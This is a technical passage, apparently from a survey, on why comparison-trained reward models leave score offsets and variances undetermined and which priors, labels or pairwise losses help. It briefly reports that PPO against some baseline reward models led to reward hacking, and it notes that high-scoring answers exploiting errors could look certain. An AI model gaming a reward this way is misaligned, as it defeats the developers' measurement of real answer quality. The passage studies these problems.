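| 100 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |

Because the two scores are correlated, the margin between them can be almost certain even when neither score is. The judgements rule out nearly every pair of scores except those about 1 apart, but the two scores can still rise and fall together.

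The floor is lower when there are more answers. With 100 answers it is 1% of the prior variance, a standard deviation of 0.1. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, which treats the 100 scores as independent and so implies that their average is almost certainly within 0.3 of zero. If the prompt is so hard that all 100 answers are bad, that implication may be badly wrong, and comparisons among the answers can't correct it.

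### Can anyone test a prior on the offset?

Bayesians often choose between priors by their evidence, the probability that each prior gives to the data. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set the parameters of their prior this way. One can choose t this way too, because the prior variance of a margin is 2t². If t is too small, the prior gives lopsided votes too low a probability.

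The same method can't choose a prior for the offset. Adding a shared random offset with variance v to all the scores for a prompt raises each score's prior variance from t² to t² + v but doesn't change the distribution of the margins. Any set of comparisons within prompts therefore has the same marginal likelihood for every v. Yet with two answers and t = 1, each score's standard deviation after unlimited comparisons is 0.71 if v is 0 and 3.08 if v is 9.

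This gives the remark by Xu and colleagues a precise meaning. Assigning a prior to a pointwise model is easy, but the data cannot change part of that prior, and the error bar on a score depends on that part.

Sometimes a developer has a reason to choose one prior over another. Suppose a score of zero means "barely acceptable", and the developer knows that answer A's score is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Answer B's score has a prior standard deviation of 2. Unlimited comparisons of A with B would reduce B's standard deviation to about 0.1, because they fix the difference between the two scores. Here the objection succeeds, and B's error bar is meaningful. But the developer needed a definition of zero and some knowledge of A's absolute quality, which did not come from comparisons.

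### Two confident posteriors that disagree

The floor of t²/n applies when each answer has its own independent score. If a model shares parameters between answers, its error bar can be much smaller, and can even shrink to zero, without any better evidence about the level.

Suppose the weight in the model that gives half a point for each correct step is unknown and has a normal prior. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior for the weight narrows around 0.5. The score of an answer with 12 correct steps approaches 6, and its error bar shrinks towards zero. A second modeller uses the same prior but counts steps relative to the prompt's average of 11. Each comparison has the same likelihood in both models, so the posterior for the weight is the same. The second modeller's score for the same answer approaches 0.5, and its error bar also shrinks towards zero.

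Both posteriors are proper, and both modellers end up certain. Their scores differ by 5.5, although they agree on every margin. So a narrow Bayesian error bar on a score does not show that the data determined the score.

### Leaving the level out of the prior

One solution is to put the prior only on quantities that comparisons can inform. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparative judgement in schools, where assessors decide which of two pieces of work is better instead of marking each one. It requires the scores to sum to zero and places a normal prior on the scores that satisfy this constraint. Each margin has a prior variance of 2t², the same as with independent scores. The prior variance of a single score becomes t²(1 − 1/n), because each score is now relative to the average of the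 list.

On these centred scores, more data eventually outweigh the prior. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true centred scores if each pair keeps receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons. If the average information per comparison also settles to a limit, then whatever the prior, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a width that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K comparisons. The proof also covers active learning, where the choice of each pair depends on earlier results, as long as the method meets these conditions.

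No such theorem could hold for the uncentred scores above, because the posterior for their average equals the prior however large K becomes. However, the proof assumes a fixed list of items that assessors compare repeatedly, which is very different from a data set where each answer appears once.

Centring also matters for statistics that people compute from the posterior. Jayasinghe and colleagues measure the reliability of a ranking as

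1 − (average posterior variance of the scores) / (variance of their posterior means).

If the posterior means have a variance of 1 and the average posterior variance is 0.1, the reliability is 0.9. An undetermined offset with a variance of 0.5 would add 0.5 to every posterior variance and lower the reliability to 0.4, although the ranking would be as certain as before.

### The Laplace approximation for a linear reward head

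Reward models have to score answers that nobody has judged, so they need a prior on parameters instead of on a list of scores. *RewardUQ* includes a simple model of this kind. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features z, and the score is θᵀz, a weighted sum of those features. Only the weights θ are uncertain. Their prior is normal, with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight.

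The exact posterior has no simple formula, so *RewardUQ* uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution. This takes two steps. The first finds the most probable weights, by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. The second measures the curvature at that point, which is the matrix

H = Σ q(1 − q)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the winner and the loser, q is the predicted probability that the winner wins, and I is the identity matrix. The approximate posterior has its centre at the most probable weights, and its covariance is H⁻¹.

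*RewardUQ* leaves out the factors q(1 − q), following earlier work on choosing new labels, because without them a program can update H one comparison at a time. A pair with q = 0.99 then counts as much as an evenly split pair, though it should count only about 1/25 as much. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, leaving out these factors makes the standard deviations at most half as large as they should be wherever the data dominate the prior. *RewardUQ* multiplies the deviations by an adjustable factor to get its intervals, which can correct their overall size but not the relative weight of different pairs.

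The first term of H contains only differences between features, so the weight of a feature that describes only the prompt keeps its prior variance of 1/λ. The approximation gives a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for a score and √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)) for a margin.

Suppose the first feature describes the topic of the prompt and the second records whether the answer includes a worked example. Two answers have features z = (3, 1) and z′ = (3, 0). With λ = 1 and 99 comparisons between answers that differ only in the second feature, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100 if we omit the factors q(1 − q). The variance of the first score is then 9/1 + 1/100 = 9.01 and that of the second is 9/1 = 9, so both scores have a standard deviation of about 3.0. The difference z − z′ is (0, 1), so the margin has a standard deviation of √(1/100) = 0.1.

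The next table repeats the calculation with other values of λ.

| λ | Diagonal of H | Deviation of first score | Deviation of second score | Deviation of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 99.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1, 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100, 199 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Developers usually choose λ so that a model predicts new comparisons well. Here that choice also changes the score's error bar by a factor of 100, but it hardly affects the margin's error bar.

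The way *RewardUQ* turns score deviations into bounds on a preference makes this worse. It adds the two deviations, as it does for ensembles. If the predicted margin is 1 and λ is 1, intervals of one deviation on each side put the preference probability anywhere between 0.007 and 0.999. Using the deviation of the margin instead gives a range from 0.71 to 0.75. (The Bayesian head still had the highest ranking scores in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* tested, so its real features may be less extreme than those in this example.)

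*RewardUQ* applies a centring penalty to its ensembles, but its formula for the Bayesian head doesn't include one. Adding the penalty η(r⁺ + r⁻)² for each pair would add 2η(z⁺ + z⁻)(z⁺ + z⁻)ᵀ to H. If η is 0.01 and all 99 comparisons involve prompts with a topic value of 3, the penalty reduces the deviation of each score from 3.0 to 0.36 and leaves that of the margin at 0.10. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to 99 imaginary observations, one per pair, that the two scores add up to roughly zero, and the whole reduction in the scores' deviation comes from these observations.

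### Measuring scores from a reference

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the same linear model without a prior on the weights. They prove a bound on the error in the estimated weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ) ≤ C²[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²],

where θ now stands for the true weights and M is λI plus the average of (z − z′)(z − z′)ᵀ over the n compared pairs. There are d features, B limits the size of the weights, C is a constant, and γ is a number that shrinks as the largest possible score grows. The matrix M has the same structure as H. If compared answers never differ in some feature, M has only λ in that direction, so the bound allows a large error in the weight of that feature.

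Zhu and colleagues use this bound to choose a policy cautiously. They consider all the weights that satisfy the bound and pick the policy whose lowest expected score over those weights is highest. This amounts to subtracting from the estimated score a multiple of

√((z − v)ᵀM⁻¹(z − v)),

where z is now the policy's average feature vector and v is a reference vector that the user chooses. Subtracting v from every feature vector doesn't change which policy has the highest estimated score, but it does change the penalties.

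They illustrate this with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The answers differ only in the second feature, so M is diagonal with entries λ and 1 + λ. Without a reference, the penalty for the first answer grows without limit as λ approaches zero. With the second answer's feature vector as the reference v, the penalty never exceeds 1.

The reference can also change the decision. Suppose λ is 0.01, the multiple is 1, and the first answer's estimated score is 0.5 higher than the second's. Without a reference, the penalties are 10.05 and 10.00, and the rule picks the first answer because the 0.05 difference in penalties is smaller than its 0.5 lead. With the second answer as the reference, the penalties are 0.995 and 0, so the first answer's penalty exceeds its lead and the rule picks the second.

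Zhu and colleagues penalize a policy's average features, and every policy faces the same prompts, so one reference vector v is enough for many prompts. If v is the average feature vector of a reference policy, subtracting it cancels the features that describe only the prompt. A penalty on individual answers would need a separate reference for each prompt.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. For new comparisons, they suggest choosing the pair with the largest √((z − z′)ᵀM⁻¹(z − z′)), where z − z′ is the pair's feature difference. A developer who instead labelled the answers with the most uncertain scores could keep choosing prompts with large topic features, where no number of comparisons would reduce the uncertainty.

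Caution about score differences can be valuable. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which picking the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n is. The loss from their cautious rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These results assume fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues note that the rule may not be directly usable when the reward model is a full neural network.

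### The preference kernel

A Gaussian process extends the same reasoning beyond weighted sums of known features. It is a prior on the whole score function f, under which the scores of any list of items are jointly normal. A kernel k(a, b) gives the covariance between the scores of items a and b, and is usually larger for more similar items. In a reward model, an item would be a prompt together with an answer.

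Chu and Ghahramani place such a prior on a pointwise score and learn from comparisons, using Thurstone's normal curve in place of the sigmoid. Their predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(2σ² + V_aa + V_bb − 2V_ab)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ and V are the posterior means and covariances of the scores, and σ² is the variance of the noise in judging each item. The last three terms under the root add up to the variance of the margin. Suppose 2σ² is 1, the expected margin is 1, each score has a variance of 9.5, and the margin has a variance of 0.05. The formula gives 0.84. Someone who left out the covariance V_ab would get 0.59, and would mistake uncertainty about the level for uncertainty about which item is better.

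Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, remove the single scores from the calculation altogether. They define g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) and apply Bayesian inference to g. Since f has a normal prior, g has one too, and expanding the covariance of f(a) − f(b) with f(c) − f(d) gives its kernel:

k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

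This "preference kernel" measures how much a modeller can learn about a comparison of c with d from a comparison of a with b. It also makes g(b, a) equal to −g(a, b), so the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a add up to one.

Suppose a and b answer prompt x, c and d answer prompt x′, and k includes a term h(x, x′) that depends only on the prompts. This term amounts to a prior on the offsets. It appears in all four parts of the preference kernel, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. For example, if two answers to one prompt each have a prior variance of 10 and their covariance is 9, the prior variance of the margin is 10 − 9 − 9 + 10 = 2. Removing a shared term of 9 leaves variances of 1 and a covariance of 0, so the margin's variance is still 2. People with different priors on the offsets but the same prior on the margins will therefore reach the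 same posterior for every margin.

Houlsby and colleagues use g to decide which pair to label next. They look for a pair whose outcome each plausible function g predicts confidently, but which is uncertain when their predictions are averaged. Offsets don't affect this choice.

Houlsby and colleagues prove that learning a pointwise Gaussian process from comparisons is equivalent to classifying pairs with the preference kernel. This limits the argument of Xu and colleagues, who prefer pairwise models partly because predicting a winner is a well-defined classification problem. A developer can keep a pointwise model and get sound uncertainty about its margins without choosing a prior for the offset. When comparisons are scarce, the uncertainty of a margin still depends on the prior and the choice of features. New comparisons can reveal that those choices are poor, but they can never reveal a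 poor prior on the offset.

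## What extra labels would fix the scores and their variances?

A prior or a centring penalty sets a level for the scores. To learn the level instead, a developer needs labels whose probabilities would change if all the scores for a prompt moved up or down together, such as ratings of single answers or comparisons across prompts. A fixed reference answer for each prompt doesn't determine the level, but it gives the scores a clear meaning.

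### Ratings of single answers

Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 5, and an answer's average rating is a + b·r(x, y), with the same a and b for every prompt. The developer sets a to 3, so a score of zero corresponds to the middle of the scale. Comparisons show that the scores of two haiku differ by 1, and their average ratings are 4 and 3.5, so b is 0.5 and the scores are 2 and 1. If one answer to a tax question has an average rating of 2.5, its score is −1, and comparisons give the other answers' scores relative to it. Once the two haiku ratings have fixed b, each other prompt needs only one rated answer.

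More data now reduce the uncertainty about the level. If ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.8, a single rating estimates the level for its prompt with a standard deviation of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Sixteen independent ratings reduce this to 0.4.

The weak point is the assumption that a is the same for every prompt. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the average marks of the harshest and the most generous annotator differed by 1.35 points, which would be 2.7 on the score scale here. If one person rates all the answers to a prompt, that person's harshness looks like low quality. Assigning several people to each prompt at random reduces this error, but collecting more ratings from the same person doesn't. People may also rate answers relative to the prompt's difficulty, so that a 4 means "good for such a hard question" and a wrong answer to a hard prompt may get a high score.

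Even so, ratings appear to carry useful information about levels, since they helped the models of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski to select answers across prompts.

### Comparisons across prompts

A developer can also ask people which of two answers to different prompts serves its own prompt better. Each judgement adds an edge between two components of the comparison graph. If the answers to each prompt are already connected, joining the roughly 33,000 prompts of Ouyang and colleagues would take at least 32,999 of these edges. The scores would then be determined except for one constant added to every score in the data set. A developer could use them to pick the best 30% of all answers, but not to decide which answers are safe to show to a user.

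The arrangement of the edges affects the precision. Suppose 100 people judge each edge and split about evenly, so each estimated difference has a variance of 0.04. If the edges form a chain, the estimated difference in level between two prompts 25 edges apart has a standard deviation of 1. If every prompt is instead linked to one common answer, any two prompts are two edges apart and the standard deviation is 0.28. Lopsided edges are much less useful, because with a 99% preference, 100 judgements give a variance of about 1 instead of 0.04.

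Comparing a haiku with tax advice is probably harder than comparing two haiku, so the judgements may be noisier. If the noise is twice as large, a true difference of 2 looks like a difference of 1. The developer can check for this by comparing two haiku with the same tax answer. If one haiku beats the other by a margin of 1, its margin over the tax answer should be 1 larger than the other's. If it is only 0.5 larger, judgements across prompts are twice as noisy, and the developer can rescale them. If no rescaling makes the margins add up, people are not using a single scale of quality for both prompts.

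### A reference answer for each prompt

The score of one reference answer per prompt can be fixed at zero by convention. Every other score is then a margin over the reference, which comparisons determine. For any prompt, a score of 1 means that 73% of judges would prefer the answer to the reference. The reference must appear in enough comparisons to be connected to the other answers.

Comparisons don't show how good the reference is. If a language model writes the references, they may be excellent on easy prompts and wrong on hard ones, so a score of 1 could describe a superb answer on one prompt and a slightly less wrong answer on another. A developer could have experts check that every reference is barely acceptable, so that zero means the same thing on every prompt. But the information about quality would then come from the experts' labels on single answers, not from the comparisons.

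### Models that predict a mean and a variance

Some reward models output two numbers for each answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s. Under these models, the answer's value to a randomly chosen judge follows a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. A blunt answer that half of people love and half hate may have the same r as a bland answer that everyone finds passable, but it has a larger s. Because s represents disagreement among people, more data make the estimate of s more accurate but don't drive it to zero. It also doesn't measure a lack of data, since the network may output a small s even for an unfamiliar prompt.

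The probability that a judge prefers the first answer is

Φ((r1 − r2)/√(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76. If one standard deviation is 3, it falls to 0.62. A Bradley-Terry model can express the same change only by shrinking the margin.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons cannot determine two things in this model, the offset of the means and the shared scale of the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant b to every mean leaves r1 − r2 unchanged. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a positive number c also leaves the probability unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scale problem because it fixes the size of the noise.

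The proof uses one b and one c for all prompts, but if people compare only answers to the same prompt, both can vary with the prompt. Replacing r by c(x)r + b(x) and s by c(x)s changes no prediction, because the two answers in each comparison share the same x. For example, if two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, means of 16 and 6 with standard deviations of 10 fit equally well. So a larger s on one prompt than on another doesn't show that people disagree more about the first.

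When a prompt has few answers, comparisons leave more than b and c undetermined. The model has 2n numbers for n answers, so comparisons must determine the 2n − 2 that remain after setting aside b and c. They provide n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities, which is one probability for two unknowns when n = 2, and three for four when n = 3. There are enough probabilities only when a prompt has four or more answers. Most reward-model data have two answers per prompt, so the split of the variance between them comes from what the network has learned from other prompts.

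This can change which answer a cautious developer picks. Suppose the developer ranks answers by r − s. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1, the first answer wins, 0 against −1. With standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.1, the preference probability is still 0.76, but the second answer wins, −0.1 against −0.41. (Changing b and c alone can't reverse the order, because r − s becomes c(r − s) + b for both answers.)

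### Two thresholds per answer

The remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* is to label single answers by whether their value reaches each of two thresholds, τ1 and τ2. The share of judges for whom an answer passes threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s).

Write z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. The two equations have the solution

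s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2), r = τ1 + s·z1.

Suppose we set the thresholds at 0 and 1 by convention, and estimate from the data that an answer passes them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Then z1 is 1.28 and z2 is −0.52, so s = 1/1.81 = 0.55 and r = 0.55 × 1.28 = 0.71. The two thresholds fix the zero and the unit of the score scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

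One threshold would not be enough to fix both the score and its variance, because it determines only (r − τ)/s. The same value could come from an answer slightly above the threshold with little disagreement or from one far above it with a lot. In a Bradley-Terry model, the noise has a fixed size, so one threshold is enough to fix the level of the scores.

Thresholds work best for answers near them. If the second probability in the example were 0.32 instead of 0.30, r would move only from 0.71 to 0.73. For an excellent answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, changing 0.95 to 0.97 moves r from 3.4 to 5.2. The paper also warns that labels from extreme thresholds carry little information and that thresholds too close together are nearly redundant.

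The model is a language model with two output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. Its training loss is the usual loss on comparisons plus λ times the loss on the threshold labels, which sort answers into three classes (below both thresholds, between them, or above both). The paper proves a bound on the error in r and log s that depends mainly on the smaller of the two data sets, so adding comparisons barely lowers the bound when there are few threshold labels. In the proof, only the threshold labels identify r and s, so comparisons would be unnecessary with unlimited threshold labels.

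The theory also assumes that a judge's values for two answers vary independently, but some judges are more generous than others. Suppose generosity has a standard deviation of 1 across judges, and each answer's value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Threshold labels then give each answer a standard deviation of 1.12. In a comparison, a judge's generosity raises both answers equally and cancels, so the true standard deviation of the difference is only 0.71, while the formula uses 1.58. If the means are 0.5 apart, the model predicts that 62% of judges prefer the better answer, but 76% do, so no single value of s fits both kinds of label.

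### What the threshold labels gained

In a simulation where the true means and standard deviations were known, the model with threshold labels recovered both. It outperformed the same model without threshold labels even when 40% of the labels were corrupted. The simulation tests identification directly, although its labels came from exactly the distribution that the theory assumes.

The experiments on real data used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which several people judge each pair, and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models judge instead of people. The researchers dropped pairs with tied votes, which are the pairs with the most disagreement. The baselines were a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of votes, another trained on the majority vote, and a mean-variance model without threshold labels. The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward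 model picks the better of two answers. The last column gives the range over three sources of threshold labels.

| Training data | Parameters | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority | Mean-variance | With threshold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
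| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

In every row at least one source of labels beat all the baselines, but all three sources did so in only two rows. The largest gain was on MultiPref with the smallest model, where two of the baselines scored below chance. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the best model with threshold labels scored 0 to 1.4 percentage points above the best baseline.

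The paper also tested reward models trained on MultiPref in best-of-n sampling and PPO, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The models with threshold labels did best in best-of-n sampling. PPO with the mean-variance or majority-vote baseline soon led to reward hacking, while PPO with the threshold-label models remained stable. Ranking answers by a low quantile of their distribution, such as r − 1.28s, worked better than ranking them by a high one.

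None of these tests on real data shows that the labels fixed the level or the scale. RewardBench accuracy, calibration on pairs and best-of-n sampling all compare answers to the same prompt, so changing b(x) or c(x) does not affect the results. A suitable test would compare predicted pass rates with pass rates from human judges on new prompts.

### Where the labels came from

The researchers applied the thresholds automatically to scores from an external Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness. They subtracted the average score over the training set and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

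This makes it hard to interpret s as disagreement among people. Each source gives an answer one score, which either passes a threshold or fails it. (The DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from their output.) If a network could predict these pass/fail labels perfectly, the threshold loss would push s towards zero, however much people disagreed. In a less accurate network, the threshold labels make s reflect how unpredictable the external score is. Vote shares in the comparisons do reflect human disagreement, but they can't determine its scale.

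The level of the scores also comes from the model that supplies the labels. An earlier Skywork model was trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the one used here was too, its scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which subtracting one average from the whole training set doesn't remove. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and two tax answers deserve 0.5 and −0.5. If the external model adds 3 to all tax answers, they score 3.5 and 2.5, and both pass both thresholds. The new model then learns to score both as excellent, and more labels from the same source only make it more certain. The DeepSeek marks at least refer to a described scale, but they reflect the standards of DeepSeek's models, which may differ from people's.

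The labels also contain information about which answer is better, for example when one answer passes both thresholds and its rival passes neither. On RewardBench the three label sources scored 93.1%, 86.1% and 81.7%, better than most of the models in the table, and no baseline received their labels. Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge. Copying can't explain all of it, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 83.1% with labels from the source that scored 81.7%. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same external scores would help show how much of the gain comes from copying. HelpSteer2 already has human ratings of single answers, so a developer could derive the thresholds from those instead.

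### Learning the variance from ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains its model, URM, on ratings instead of comparisons, so the rating scale fixes both the level of the scores and their spread. URM predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes in HelpSteer2, such as helpfulness and coherence. Adding 1 to every mean would make the observed ratings less likely, and so would doubling every standard deviation.

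Having the right labels is not sufficient, because the loss must also use them properly. Lou and colleagues tried two losses. Maximum likelihood adjusts s² towards the average squared gap between the ratings and their predicted mean. The alternative draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating R. The average penalty is

(r − R)² + s²,

which is always smallest at s = 0, however widely ratings vary. In training, the standard deviations duly shrank to around 0.01. This second loss gave the higher accuracy on RewardBench, 92.9% against 91.7% from one starting model and 89.9% against 87.6% from another, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version with meaningless variances.

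URM computes the reward as a weighted sum of the attribute scores, but it computes uncertainty as the unweighted sum of their variances. An attribute with almost no effect on the reward can therefore make the reward look very uncertain. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three URMs and take the largest gap between their scores. Because all three learn the same rating scale, this gap doesn't include the free offsets that affect ensembles trained on comparisons.

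### Learning the variance from comparisons alone

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no extra labels. PURM draws a margin from a normal distribution with mean r1 − r2 and variance s1² + s2², and averages the sigmoid of that margin to get the preference probability. The sigmoid has a fixed scale, so multiplying every r and s by the same number changes the predictions. The offset of the scores is still undetermined, because the predictions depend only on the difference r1 − r2 and the variances. A single pair's preference probability also can't determine both the mean and the variance of the margin. For example, a probability of 73% could come from a margin of exactly 1, or from one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8.

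The paper argues that the variance shrinks when the model predicts a comparison correctly and grows when it predicts one wrongly. That holds for the loss in the derivation, which is the logarithm of the average sigmoid. But the code in the appendix averages the logarithm of the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid is concave, so any spread around the mean makes the loss worse, and the best variance is always zero. If the experiments used that code, the variances can't have measured disagreement.

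PURM's uncertainty for an answer is not s itself but the average overlap between the answer's distribution and those of other answers, including answers to other prompts. The overlap between two distributions is

√(2s1s2/(s1² + s2²)) exp(−(r1 − r2)²/(4(s1² + s2²))).

The overlap measure equals 1 when the two score distributions have equal means and standard deviations of 1. Adding 4 to every score for one of the two prompts reduces it to 0.14, although no preference has changed. The measure also raises a concern about reward hacking, because an answer that exploits an error and earns an unusually high score overlaps little with earlier answers and so counts as certain.

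PURM nevertheless did well in PPO. Performance, as scored by a separate reward model trained on held-out data, began to fall after about 3,000 steps with PURM and about 1,500 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Without the uncertainty penalty, PURM had only a slight advantage, so the penalty helped, even if it measures something other than uncertainty about an answer.

### Ratings as categories

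*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, taken from a language model's probabilities for the nine digits. The predicted preference for the first answer is the chance that a rating drawn for it exceeds one drawn for the second.

Comparisons depend only on the order of the ratings, so they don't fix absolute scores even on a bounded scale. Ratings of 4 and 3 fit a unanimous preference as well as 9 and 8 do. Comparisons don't determine the variances either. If people split evenly between two answers, the model fits perfectly when it gives the first a 5 with certainty and the second a 1 or a 9 with equal probability. It fits just as well with the two distributions swapped, so the data don't show which answer divides people. The language model's prior knowledge of what a 7 out of 9 means may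 keep the ratings at a sensible level, but the comparisons don't test whether it does.

Some versions of the model also train on labels of good, normal or bad, which correspond to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. These work as threshold labels. They fix an answer's level to within a band of three ratings, but its place within that band still depends on comparisons. For general data, an AI annotator produced the labels, with simple manual correction, so here too most of the standard comes from the annotator.

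For four model sizes, the extra labels raised accuracy on the correctness part of PPE by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The paper suggests noise in the AI labels as a possible cause, and reports steadier gains on role-playing data with finer manual labels. It also tested the level of the scores directly, which accuracy within prompts doesn't measure. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The model trained only on comparisons put most of them on the correct side of 5, and the extra labels moved the good ones towards 7–9 and the bad ones towards 1–3. These are the easiest cases, though, and a threshold also has to work on the answers in between.

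## How does a pairwise model avoid the problem, and at what cost?

A pairwise model outputs one number for each pair of answers, so it has no individual scores that an offset could shift. With the right loss, unlimited judgements of a pair determine that number uniquely. But the model takes more computation to run, and its outputs may depend on the order of the answers or form cycles that no ranking can match.

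### One target for each pair

Suppose a share q of judges prefer y1 to y2, and the model outputs p for the two answers in that order. The expected cross-entropy, the usual loss for a problem with two classes, is

L(p) = −q log sigmoid(p) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−p).

Its slope is sigmoid(p) − q, and its curvature is sigmoid(p)(1 − sigmoid(p)), which is positive for every finite p. The loss is therefore strictly convex and can have only one minimum. If q is neither 0 nor 1, the minimum is where sigmoid(p) equals q, so the target is

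p = log(q/(1 − q)).

If 73% of judges prefer the first answer, the pairwise model's output should be about 1, the log-odds of that preference. Adding 10 to this output would raise the loss from 0.58 to 2.97, whereas adding 10 to both scores in a pointwise model would leave its loss unchanged.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit of the preference probability equals the margin between the two answers' scores, so pointwise and pairwise models estimate the same quantity. The pairwise model leaves out the part of the scores that comparisons can't determine, but learns nothing extra about the answers.

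If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, pointwise and pairwise models have different targets. The margins in the closest Bradley-Terry model can depend on how often annotators see each pair, as in the earlier example of cyclic preferences. An unrestricted pairwise model has a separate output for each pair, so showing a pair more often gives its loss more weight but doesn't change which outputs minimize the total loss. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage of pairwise models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, but add that with limited data or an imperfect network, the predictions will still be better where there are more comparisons.

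### The pointwise model as a special case

A pointwise model is a pairwise model with the restriction

p(x, y1, y2) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2),

as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also notes. The restriction forces the outputs to add up, so p(x, a, c) must equal p(x, a, b) + p(x, b, c). Ten answers form 45 pairs, but a pointwise model can choose only nine margins freely, and these fix the other 36.

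If a pairwise model's outputs are additive, meaning that p(x, a, c) = p(x, a, b) + p(x, b, c), a developer can turn them into scores by choosing a reference answer z and setting r(x, y) = p(x, y, z). Choosing a different reference shifts all the scores by the same amount, so converting the outputs into single scores brings back the undetermined offset.

### A loss that can't be won by position

Xu and colleagues first write the pairwise loss as

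−log sigmoid(p(x, winner, loser)),

with the winner listed first in every example. This is safe for a pointwise model, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the margin. A pairwise network could instead ignore the answers and output 10 every time, which gives a loss of 0.00005. Larger constants bring the loss even closer to zero. If 73 of 100 judges choose a over b, the network sees (a, b) 73 times and (b, a) 27 times, and a larger output always lowers the loss. Neither p(x, a, b) nor p(x, b, a) has a finite target.

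One remedy is to list the answers in random order, or in both orders, and add a label z, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. The loss is then

−z log sigmoid(p(x, y1, y2)) − (1 − z) log sigmoid(−p(x, y1, y2)).

Always outputting 10 now gives an average loss of 5, because the winner is listed second in half of the pairs. The best constant output is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. For each ordered pair, the expected loss is the function L(p) above, so the target is unique.

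The other remedy is to make the model antisymmetric, so that p(x, y1, y2) = −p(x, y2, y1). Any network f becomes antisymmetric if the developer runs it in both orders and uses

p(x, y1, y2) = (f(x, y1, y2) − f(x, y2, y1))/2.

A constant cancels from this difference, so listing the winner first does no harm. Munos and colleagues also write their loss with the winner first, but explicitly assume that the probabilities of y beating y′ and y′ beating y sum to one.

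Xu and colleagues try to use the first remedy by adding a reversed copy of each example with the label 0, but their printed formula undoes it. For that label, the loss is −log sigmoid(p(x, y2, y1)). Since y2 is the winner in a reversed copy, this term puts the winner first again, and a large constant output still drives the loss to zero. Replacing p(x, y2, y1) with −p(x, y1, y2) would correct the formula. The two expressions are equal in an antisymmetric model, but this network takes both answers as one text, and its design doesn't guarantee antisymmetry.

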